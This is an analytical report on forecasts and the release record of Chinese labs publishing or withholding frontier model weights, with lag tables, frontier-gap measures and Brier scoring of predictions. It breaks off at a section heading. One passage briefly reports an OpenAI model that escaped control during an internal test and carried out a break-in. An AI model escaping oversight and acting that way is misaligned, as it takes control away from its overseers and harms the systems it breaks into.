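# Forecasts and warning signs of Chinese AI labs withholding frontier model weights

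## What counts as withholding weights, and how forecasts of it are judged

A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text and then answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks. Its developer can run the model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it, or publish the model as a file for anyone to download. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models on private servers. Since January 2025, a group of Chinese companies has published many of its best models for free download. Businesses and researchers worldwide now build on those models, and observers have repeatedly predicted that the releases will end. Because a company can stop publishing gradually, checking these predictions requires a fixed definition of "end".

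### Weights, and what publication changes

Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a language model as an enormous collection of numbers. These numbers are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model can predict text, and they hold much of what it has learned. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained weights for download, with or without the training data and code. "Open source" properly means more than open weights, and most developers who publish weights keep their training code and datasets to themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

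Customers of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers, but they never get a copy of the model. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, keep their data there, retrain the model on their own examples (fine-tuning) and pass altered copies to others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone holding the weights can trivially switch off external filters against harmful use, and that enough fine-tuning undoes the safeguards trained into any model. However, the largest models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, so many people use open models through hosting companies instead of running them themselves.

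A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. A developer that hosts its model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, repair a fault or shut the model down, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that it loses these controls over every downloaded copy. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights. Download sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept the file can post it again. Developers can embed hidden signals that help trace models derived from their own, although *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds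 such signals harder to sustain in open models than in hosted ones.

Developers cannot recall weights they have published, so a forecast of closure can only concern future models. If every Chinese developer stopped releasing weights tomorrow, the models already published would stay in circulation. A developer that withholds a model can still decide to publish it at any time.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the main developers

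On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that works through problems step by step before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), followed by further rounds of both. DeepSeek (2025) announced performance on par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and released the weights, the paper and a paid API on the same day. R1's MIT licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. Investors had not expected such a capable and cheap model from China, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest single-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history.

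Doubts about how long this openness could last arose within weeks of R1's release. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview from that time, the investor Kevin Xu said the company was open because a hedge fund paid for its research and nobody expected revenue from it. He called it an open question whether DeepSeek could keep publishing in perpetuity. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, worried instead that Beijing would control releases once models became powerful enough to help someone hack a hospital. Money and state control have remained the two main grounds for predicting closure. Nineteen months after R1, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases had continued amid constant speculation that the government would end them.

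Developers have their own reasons to publish weights. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists five explanations, including national prestige and the wish to undercut American companies' revenue. Open weights also let other firms run a model that its maker lacks the chips to serve, and a large user base may later buy the maker's paid products.

Most of the relevant events involve eight companies. The descriptions of the first four come mainly from *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of Chinese open models.

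| Developer | Main models | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V and R series | Start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Alibaba (Qwen team) | Qwen | E-commerce group and China's leading cloud provider |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Beijing start-up with Alibaba and Tencent among its backers |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM | Start-up from Tsinghua University, with some state funding |
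| MiniMax | M series | Shanghai start-up |
| ByteDance | Seed, Doubao | Owner of TikTok |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Owner of the messaging service WeChat |
| Baidu | Ernie | Search company that championed closed models until it published Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 |

### Degrees of withholding

Each of these companies offers several models at once, and the forecasts that matter concern its flagship, the most capable general-purpose model it offers the public at a given date. The frontier is the level of the most capable models in the world at that date, and a flagship may fall short of it. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, the model generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Moonshot's own benchmarks. The release lag is the number of days between when a model first becomes available to the public and when its developer publishes the weights.

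A developer can hold back a flagship to six degrees, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Weights on the day of launch. R1 is the standard case, with a release lag of zero.
2. Weights after a lag. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 17 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, as Xinhua (2026) reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*. The release lag was ten days.
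3. Weights under a restrictive licence. Anyone can download the file, but the terms limit what some users may do with it. The licence of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 is a mild example. It requires a credit to the model from products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.
4. Smaller siblings only. The developer publishes the lesser models of a family and keeps the flagship on its servers, as OpenAI and Google do.
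5. API only. Outsiders can use the model through the servers of the developer or a partner, and the developer publishes no part of the family. Anthropic sells Claude this way.
6. No public access, or none overseas. The developer keeps the model in-house or serves only customers in China. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites a 2026 Reuters report that Chinese officials had met AI companies behind closed doors to discuss restricting foreign access to their frontier models.

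The order is imperfect, since a restrictive licence can accompany a prompt release or a late one. Forecasters still need a cutoff, so this report counts a flagship as withheld if the public cannot download its weights within 90 days of first public access, or if the developer announces that the weights will stay closed. The 90-day limit is a convention. It allows for a staggered launch like Kimi K3's but is short enough that a model published on the last day still has some value to the people who download it.

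The count of days starts with a launch open to any paying customer, not a preview for selected users. Weights released under a restrictive licence count as published, but leaked or stolen weights do not, because the developer did not choose to release them. If the weights appear on day 120, the record should show that the developer withheld the flagship and later changed its mind.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max shows why such details matter. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported a limited preview on 11 November 2026 and a full launch on 16 November, and wrote that the weights were staying closed. According to a more exact Korean-language summary of the launch post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Alibaba promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models and did not mention those of Qwen4-Max. That omission does not amount to an announcement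 that they will stay closed. Counting from the full launch, Alibaba has until 14 February 2027 to publish them, so the correct verdict in early December 2026 is "undecided".

Whether Chinese labs count as closing therefore depends on the degree of closure the person asking has in mind. The table below applies three tests to R1, Kimi K3, Qwen4-Max and its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max to users on 3 August 2026. Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* that Alibaba had promised the weights for the following week, and Alibaba has since published them.

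| Test for "closed" | R1 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights on launch day | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| No weights within 90 days | Open | Open | Open | Undecided |
| No open model in the family | Open | Open | Open | Open, if Alibaba keeps its promise |

By the strictest test three of the four launches were closed, and by the loosest test none was. Four hand-picked launches can't establish the overall trend, but they explain how careful observers reached opposite conclusions within months of each other. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, stated in March 2026 that most Chinese labs publish their code and weights. In April, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* pointed to several models that developers were offering only as hosted or proprietary products, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus,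 Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Both could be right, because Luong was counting companies that publish something, while ChinaTalk was counting products that stay closed. Neither count measures whether labs withhold their flagship models. Seedance 2.0 is a video generator, not a general-purpose model, and GLM-5-Turbo would matter only if it was Z.ai's most capable model at the time. Z.ai later published the weights of GLM-5.2.

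### How to read and score a forecast

Forecasts about these companies come as prose, stated probabilities and prices on prediction markets. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 per cent, because traders who think the event is more likely than that expect to profit by buying, and their purchases push the price up. The implied probability is approximate because fees and the cost of tying up money for months distort prices. In a market with few traders, one person's opinion can set the price.

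Interpreting a market price requires knowing the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question is settled. For example, one market might ask whether Alibaba will publish the weights of Qwen4-Max by 31 December 2026, and another whether Alibaba will withhold them under the 90-day rule. If Alibaba published them on 20 January 2027, both questions would resolve "no", and anyone who took a low price in the first market as evidence of withholding would have misread it. Schneider's expectation of controls on more powerful models came with no date or threshold, so no outcome could clearly prove it wrong.

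Most forecasts should start from a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in comparable past cases. If developers had withheld the weights of 4 of 20 comparable flagships, the base rate would be 20 per cent. Choosing the comparable cases is the hard part. Counting all Chinese flagships since R1 gives a larger sample than counting one company's, but it mixes a cloud provider with start-ups that have no cloud business to protect.

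The Brier score measures how good a forecast was. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Some versions add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. Suppose a developer launches five flagship models, publishing the weights of four and withholding those of the fifth. A forecaster who gives withholding a 20 per cent chance every time scores 0.04 on each of the four published models and 0.64 on the withheld one, an average of 0.16.

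| Forecast of withholding | Score for each published model | Score for the withheld model | Average over five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 20% every time | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% every time | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 10% for the published four, 70% for the withheld one | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.026 |

If someone gives the same probability *p* for every flagship, and a share *f* of flagships are withheld, their average score is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). Lower scores are better, so the best constant forecast is the true frequency, *p* = *f*. This is why the person who always said 80 per cent scored far worse than the person who never expected a closure, even though one did occur.

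The forecaster in the last row of the table does much better than the base rate because they could tell which launches were more likely to come without weights. This requires warning signs, which are observable events that are more likely if a developer is going to withhold its weights than if it is not.

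## What Chinese developers released and held back, January 2025 to December 2026

Between January 2025 and December 2026, Chinese developers published the weights of most of their flagship models, usually on launch day, though for several later models they did so ten to twelve days after launch. Most of the flagships without published weights came from four large platform companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Any base rate that forecasters calculate from this record depends heavily on which companies they include.

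### The release record

Calculating a release lag requires the dates when the API and the weights became available, which often come from different sources. Developers announce API access in their own product notes but usually post the weights on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), for example, gives dates for the company's API releases from R1 onwards but not for the release of the weights.

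The table below lists launches of models that became their developer's most capable general-purpose model. It leaves out many updates. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, for example, scored 68.4 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, below R1's 71.5 per cent, so R1 remained the flagship. The table also omits V3.1-Terminus, which mainly fixed faults users had reported in V3.1, and the experimental V3.2-Exp. It adds two developers to the eight introduced earlier: Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, and StepFun, a start-up in Shanghai.

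Full dates come from a developer's own page or a dated report of the release. Dates that give only a month are provisional, and so are entries of "none" for weights. These are good enough for a rough count, but settling a bet would require checking them against the developer's announcement and the model's download page.

| Developer | Flagship | First access | Weights | Lag in days | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
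| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 20 Jan 2025 | 0 | Opened |
| | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | May 2025 | About 0 | Opened |
| | V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | About 0 | Opened |
| | V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | About 0 | Opened |
| | V4 preview | 24 Apr 2026 | 24 Apr 2026 | 0 | Opened |
| | V4-Pro, official version | 13 Aug 2026 | 13 Aug 2026 | 0 | Opened |
| | V4.1-Flash | 10 Sep 2026 | 10 Sep 2026 | 0 | Opened |
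| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | Jan 2025 | None | – | Withheld |
| | Kimi K2, K2 Thinking | Jul, Nov 2025 | Same months | About 0 | Both opened |
| | Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | Jan, Apr 2026 | Same months | About 0 | Both opened |
| | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 27 Jul 2026 | 11 | Opened |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 Oct 2026 | 4 Nov 2026 | 12 | Opened |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7 | Jul, Sep, Dec 2025 | Same months | About 0 | All opened |
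| | GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | About 0 | Opened |
| | GLM-5.2 | Mid-2026 | By Jul 2026 | Unconfirmed | Opened |
| | GLM-5.3 | By Nov 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| MiniMax | M1, M2 | Jun, Oct 2025 | Same months | About 0 | Both opened |
| | M2.5 | Feb 2026 | 12 Feb 2026 | About 0 | Opened |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash | Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | About 0 | Opened |
| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | By Oct 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
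| StepFun | Step-3, Step-3.5-Flash | Jul 2025, Feb 2026 | Same months | About 0 | Both opened |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Plus | Jan 2025, Sep 2025, Apr 2026 | None | – | All withheld |
| | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Apr 2025, Feb 2026 | Same months | About 0 | Both opened |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | 3 Aug 2026 | 13 Aug 2026 | 10 | Opened |
| | Qwen4-Max | 16 Nov 2026 | Not yet | 19 so far | Undecided |
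| ByteDance | Doubao 1.5 Pro, Seed 1.6, Seed 1.8 | Jan, Jun, Dec 2025 | None | – | All withheld |
| Tencent | Hunyuan T1, Hunyuan 2.0 | Mar, Dec 2025 | None | – | Both withheld |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | Mar 2025 | Jun 2025 | About 105 | Withheld, opened later |
| | Ernie 5.0 | Nov 2025 | None | – | Withheld |

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is the flagship. DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new family, with 552 billion parameters (weights). DeepSeek's earlier V4-Pro has 1.65 trillion, but V4.1-Flash outperformed it and so became the company's flagship. DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, and by 20 October *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) listed the new version among open releases. A larger V4.1-Pro had not appeared in DeepSeek's change log by 13 November. If DeepSeek launches that model without releasing its weights,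 it will have withheld a flagship for the first time since R1.

*特稿丨开放权重模型升温 全球协同治理提速* (张, 2026), a Xinhua review of the month's AI news, reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July 2026 to analyse a break-in by an OpenAI model that had escaped control during an internal test. Safety filters on leading American models had blocked the analysis, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Z.ai must therefore have published the weights by then, though the exact release date is less certain. GLM-5.3 was available by early November, when it appeared in a benchmark comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with rival models, but the comparison does not show whether GLM-5.3's weights could be downloaded.

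The table covers only general-purpose text models, so it omits H3, a video generator that MiniMax released on 3 August 2026 and, as Zhang reported, opened the same day. H3's release is little evidence of whether MiniMax will publish its next language model.

### Working out the release lags

DeepSeek's V4 preview is the simplest case. DeepSeek offered V4-Pro and V4-Flash through its API on 24 April 2026 and describes the preview as "live & open-sourced", so the lag between API access and open weights was zero days. The 90-day clock starts with this release, even though it was called a preview, because any customer could use it.

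DeepSeek's official V4-Pro, launched in August, appeared for a few hours to be an API-only release. The programmer Simon Willison found the model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, before he could find an announcement or any weights. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, first described it as available "via API only". He guessed that the weights would follow because DeepSeek had published those of the April and July models, and he updated the post when they appeared. NVIDIA's catalogue entry, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), dates the Hugging Face release to 13 August, the day DeepSeek announced the launch. DeepSeek's launch notice covers features and prices but not weights, so silence in such a notice is weak evidence that a developer intends to withhold them.

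Kimi K3's full weights took longer to come out. The Xinhua review dates the model's launch to 16 July 2026 and the weights to 27 July, eleven days later. Other accounts put first access on 17 July, which gives the ten days quoted earlier. One-day differences like this are common when a Beijing company launches a model while it is still the previous day in America.

The release dates of Kimi K3.1 Pro also depend on the time zone. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI opened the model to users at once and promised the full weights by 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, dates the launch to 23 October, American time, and Raschka, whose calculations come up below, dates the weights to 4 November. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the Beijing dates as 24 October and 5 November. The launch and the weights are twelve days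 apart in both pairs, but mixing the pairs gives eleven or thirteen.

During those twelve days, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until the weights arrived. Maier also noted that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, before publishing it. That work could explain a short delay even if Moonshot had no plan to keep the model closed.

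Lv (2026) reports in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on 13 August. This was ten days after API access began and in the week Alibaba had promised. Tunguz (2026) dates a preview of Qwen3.8 to 19 July, so the lag is 25 days if a preview counts as first access, but the verdict stays the same. Lv adds that Alibaba had never before published the weights of a model from its top Max tier.

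| Model | First access | Weights | Lag | Lag under another reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 preview | 24 April | 24 April | 0 days | None |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August | 13 August | 10 days | 25 days, from the preview |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | 10 days, from 17 July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days | 11 or 13 days, with mixed time zones |

The verdicts depend little on the choice of a 90-day limit. Among the models with settled verdicts and known lags, developers published the weights either within two weeks or after more than three months, so a limit of 30 or 60 days would produce the same verdicts. A limit of 120 days would change only the verdict for Ernie 4.5. Baidu opened that model to users in March 2025 and published its weights at the end of June.

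Alibaba had not released Qwen4-Max's weights by 5 December, 19 days after the model's full launch. The other three delayed models had each been on sale for less time when their weights came out. The longer delay departs from the developers' recent habits, but most of the 90 days remain.

### Counts by half-year

The next table counts these verdicts by date of first access. The middle columns cover DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Xiaomi, StepFun and Alibaba, the seven developers that commentators on Chinese open models discuss most often. The last column adds the models that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu withheld. All the counts are provisional because many of the dates are.

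| Half-year | Opened | Withheld | Undecided | Withheld, with ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| July–December 2025 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| January–June 2026 | 7 | 1 | 0 | Unconfirmed |
| July–5 December 2026 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Unconfirmed |

The count omits GLM-5.2 because its launch could fall in either half of 2026. It also omits GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and any MiniMax language model after M2.5. These gaps matter most for 2026. If two of the missing models turned out to be closed, the number withheld that year would rise from one to three.

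In 2025, the ten developers withheld the weights of 10 of their 24 flagships, or 42 per cent. Leaving out ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu lowers the figure to 3 of 17, or 18 per cent. In the first half of the year, when R1 made Chinese AI famous for openness, the ten developers withheld the weights of six flagships and released those of four.

The choice of which developers to count, which commentators often leave unstated, could change the 2026 base rate just as much. The seven developers withheld one of the 13 flagships with a settled verdict, about 8 per cent. If ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu each launched one closed flagship in each half of the year, including them would raise the total to 7 of 19, or 37 per cent. This example is hypothetical, as the three companies' actual launches in 2026 still need checking.

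Leaving out companies that rarely opened their flagships is reasonable when the question is whether businesses will lose access to the open models they already use, but not when it is whether Chinese developers in general publish their best models. A forecast about one company should start from that company's own record, because Alibaba withheld three of the four flagships that the seven developers held back. The fourth, Kimi k1.5, came out in the same month as R1, before Moonshot began publishing its flagships.

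The launches also provide less evidence than their number suggests. DeepSeek and Moonshot produced 13 of the 26 opened flagships in the table of counts. A company tends to apply one policy to a series of models, so seven open releases from DeepSeek are much less useful for forecasting than seven from different companies would be. DeepSeek has opened all its flagships so far, but it could start withholding weights at its next launch if its leadership changed its mind.

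### How far the open models trailed the frontier

Several predictions that Chinese labs will withhold weights are based on the assumption that companies release them only while behind the frontier. Testing this assumption requires measuring how far behind the labs are.

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as time. They take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a progress index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It counts from the day each open model's weights became public and includes only publicly available closed models in the comparison.

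By this measure R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, counting from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

Part of each gap comes from the developer's delay in publishing. Moonshot's customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before anyone could download it. The same calculation from first access would therefore put the model 52 days behind. In general:

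gap at weights release = gap at first access + release lag

| Model | Gap at first access | Release lag | Gap at weights release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 0 days | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 84 days | 11 days | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 days | 12 days | 64 days |

A developer could therefore take the full 90 days the rule allows, more than doubling the gap for a model like K3.1 Pro, without counting as having withheld it. For people who depend on downloads, the lag matters as well as whether a model counts as withheld.

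The gap also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. On 3 December 2026, 29 days after its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open model, and Raschka put it 93 days behind the best public closed models. It scored 337 on the index, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

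This pattern helps explain why other measurements seem to contradict the shrinking gap in the table. The research group Epoch AI once estimated that the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months on its capability index. Its later estimate, for the period since January 2026, is four months. Raschka's figures for R1 and the two Kimi models measure the gap on release days, when it is smallest. Epoch's averages also include the weeks between releases, and they use different tests.

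A third estimate, from Epoch and reported by The Decoder, compares countries rather than types of model. It put Chinese models seven months behind American ones on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months since 2023. That average covers a much longer period than Epoch's figure for 2026, so the difference between the two figures does not show that the gap suddenly halved.

The choice of tests affects the measured gap even more. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and by eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, when the questions turn up in its training data. The post also found that the gap was smallest around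 the release of R1 and had grown since. It predates the latest Kimi models, so it doesn't show whether they narrowed the gap again.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are similarly uneven. On its launch day, according to Willison, it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In the benchmark figures that 问舟 published with the weights, the model nearly matched Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical command-line tasks, with 65.7 per cent against 66.4, but scored 38.1 per cent on a scientific version of the same test, where GPT-6 Astra reached 68.1.

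The model ranked lower still on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that judges how people's real tasks turn out from signs such as praise, complaints and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, it placed first among open models but thirteenth overall. These signs are noisy, but a developer would find it harder to tune a model to them than to a fixed list of questions.

K3.1 Pro's scores are also a poor guide to how close other Chinese developers are to the frontier, because an open Chinese model can be the best available at one kind of work and far behind at another. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSeek's October update of V4.1-Flash scored 42.3 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 41.8, both more than 20 points below Moonshot's model. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, DeepSeek led with 77.0 per cent, followed by Moonshot with 75.5 and Opus 5.5 with 74.2.

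All these comparisons use models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the companies' research could be larger. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because each new closed model can do valuable tasks that open models cannot yet do. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might widen their lead by training directly on user feedback, which companies do not automatically receive from people who run downloaded copies of their models.

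Chinese developers have published flagships close to the public frontier, but R1, K3 and K3.1 Pro were each two to four months behind it when their weights came out. None of these developers has yet had to decide whether to publish a model that led the world by a clear margin, so their record doesn't show what they would do.

### Why the number of open models does not answer the question

Supporters of Chinese open models often cite the total number released, say 178 in seven months, but a high total doesn't show that companies are still releasing their best models. A company that published nine small models and withheld its flagship would add nine to the total and nothing to any count of closures. Its total could even rise as it closed, if it released more small models to keep developers interested.

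Updates and adaptations also add to the numbers. One model may appear on Hugging Face as a base version, a version trained to follow instructions and several compressed copies, and other people can upload their own variants. Between January and July 2026 the number of public model collections on the site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, according to Hugging Face figures reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Over their lifetimes, 85.6 per cent of these collections had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5 per cent accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads.

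In Hugging Face data, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over a recent year, the largest share of any country. But people keep downloading old models, so this share could stay high long after every Chinese developer had stopped publishing. Most downloads are also of small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads, while those with more than 100 billion, which include almost all the flagships in the release table, account for only 1 per cent.

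The size of the largest open model published each month is a more relevant measure of withholding. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest from Chinese developers each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, so they were not publishing only small models. But size is an unreliable measure of capability. V4.1-Flash outperformed a DeepSeek model three times its size, and a developer could publish a very large but outdated model while withholding a smaller, better one.

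## Scoring the predictions made after DeepSeek-R1

The most specific early prediction, made in March 2025, was that DeepSeek would stop releasing the weights of its best models within a year. It was wrong. Most of the other predictions from the fourteen months after R1 had no deadline or didn't specify an observable event, so they can't be checked against the release record.

The verdicts here therefore include "too vague to score" and "not yet due" as well as "right", "wrong" and "partly right".

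### Dean Ball's twelve months

In March 2025, Dean Ball wrote that he did not expect DeepSeek to keep releasing open frontier models for much longer: "I give it 12 months, max." Ball writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and later worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the prediction in *AI #109*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, and created a market on it on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money.

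Mowshowitz set the terms of *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?* on Manifold. The market would resolve YES if, between 23 March 2025 and 23 March 2027, DeepSeek released a model and published its weights within three months. The model had to be clearly DeepSeek's best, and either plausibly at the frontier or a substantial advance on existing open models. It would resolve NO if DeepSeek released its best model and withheld the weights for three months. If neither happened, he would settle the market at what he judged a fair market price.

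The three-month limit is almost the same as the 90-day rule for withholding. However, a model had to be impressive for its release to resolve the market YES, while withholding any flagship could resolve it NO. For example, Mowshowitz's review of DeepSeek's V3.2, *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, rated the model good by the standards of open models but not frontier. Releasing the weights of such a model might have left the market unresolved, while withholding them would have resolved it NO.

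The first test came on 28 May 2025, when DeepSeek released R1-0528 with open weights and described it as a minor upgrade. Traders argued over whether it was good enough to count. One said that open models had trailed the best closed ones by about ten percentage points on two hard benchmarks, and that the new R1 had cut the gap to about two. The market resolved YES on 13 June.

That result barely tested Ball's prediction, because he had given DeepSeek up to twelve months and the open release came in the third. His prediction would be wrong only if DeepSeek released an open flagship after 23 March 2026. The market should have started counting on that date, but it started a year earlier, when the twelve months began. Mowshowitz called this "quite the 'off by one' error", a programmer's term for starting or ending a count one step out of place. He then opened a second market, "shifting by a year".

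An open release during the twelve months was still weak evidence against Ball, and it became stronger as the deadline approached. Suppose that, if Ball was right, DeepSeek was equally likely to close on any day of the year, and that the only alternative was for DeepSeek to stay open throughout. Let *q* be the chance that DeepSeek would still be open on a given day if Ball was right. Someone who began by giving the two possibilities equal odds should then put the chance that Ball was right at:

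*q* ÷ (1 + *q*)

| Open release | Days after 23 March 2025 | Chance of still being open if Ball was right (*q*) | Updated chance that Ball was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 66 | 82% | 45% |
| V3.1 | 151 | 59% | 37% |
| V3.2 | 253 | 31% | 23% |
| V4 preview | 397 | 0% | 0% |

R1-0528, the release that resolved the prediction market, should have lowered this forecaster's estimate by only five percentage points. The release of V3.2 in December should have lowered the estimated chance that Ball was right to about one in four. These figures assume that the possible dates for DeepSeek to stop releasing weights were evenly spread. Someone who expected it to stop early in the year should have lowered their estimate faster.

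When the twelve months ran out, DeepSeek's latest flagship was almost four months old and the company had not released V4. In Manifold's *Will DeepSeek release V4 in March 2026?* (2026), the probability of a March release had reached 78 per cent after two purchases of 200 mana each, in what one trader called a thin market. By 25 March it was 10 per cent. DeepSeek had released its models openly earlier in the twelve months, but anyone scoring Ball's prediction that week could not have told whether V4 was late or the company had changed its policy on open releases.

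The uncertainty ended on 24 April 2026, thirteen months after the prediction, when DeepSeek launched V4 and published its weights. *Open Source & the Bifurcated AI Frontier* (Cuofano, 2026) notes that the licence was again MIT. V4 also met the conditions for a YES in the second market, if Mowshowitz moved every date in his terms by a year and changed nothing else. It was DeepSeek's best model, and the company said it beat every other open model.

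V4 seems to count as a frontier model for the purposes of Ball's prediction, because he wrote of "their frontier models", which most naturally means DeepSeek's own best. Ball's defenders could object that DeepSeek itself ranked V4-Pro below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Horowitz reports in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. But R1, which prompted the discussion, had also trailed the leading closed models, so a definition that excluded V4 for trailing would exclude R1 too, and DeepSeek would have had no frontier releases to end.

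The verdict is therefore "wrong", and DeepSeek's later flagships, all open, have confirmed it. Willison also logged an open update of the smaller V4-Flash between V4's preview and its official version. The prediction doesn't get a Brier score because Ball attached no probability to it. "Max" suggests near certainty, but any specific probability would be a guess, and the score would vary widely with it. At 95 per cent it would be 0.90, close to the worst possible, but at 60 per cent it would be 0.36.

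### The 2025 prices for DeepSeek's next model

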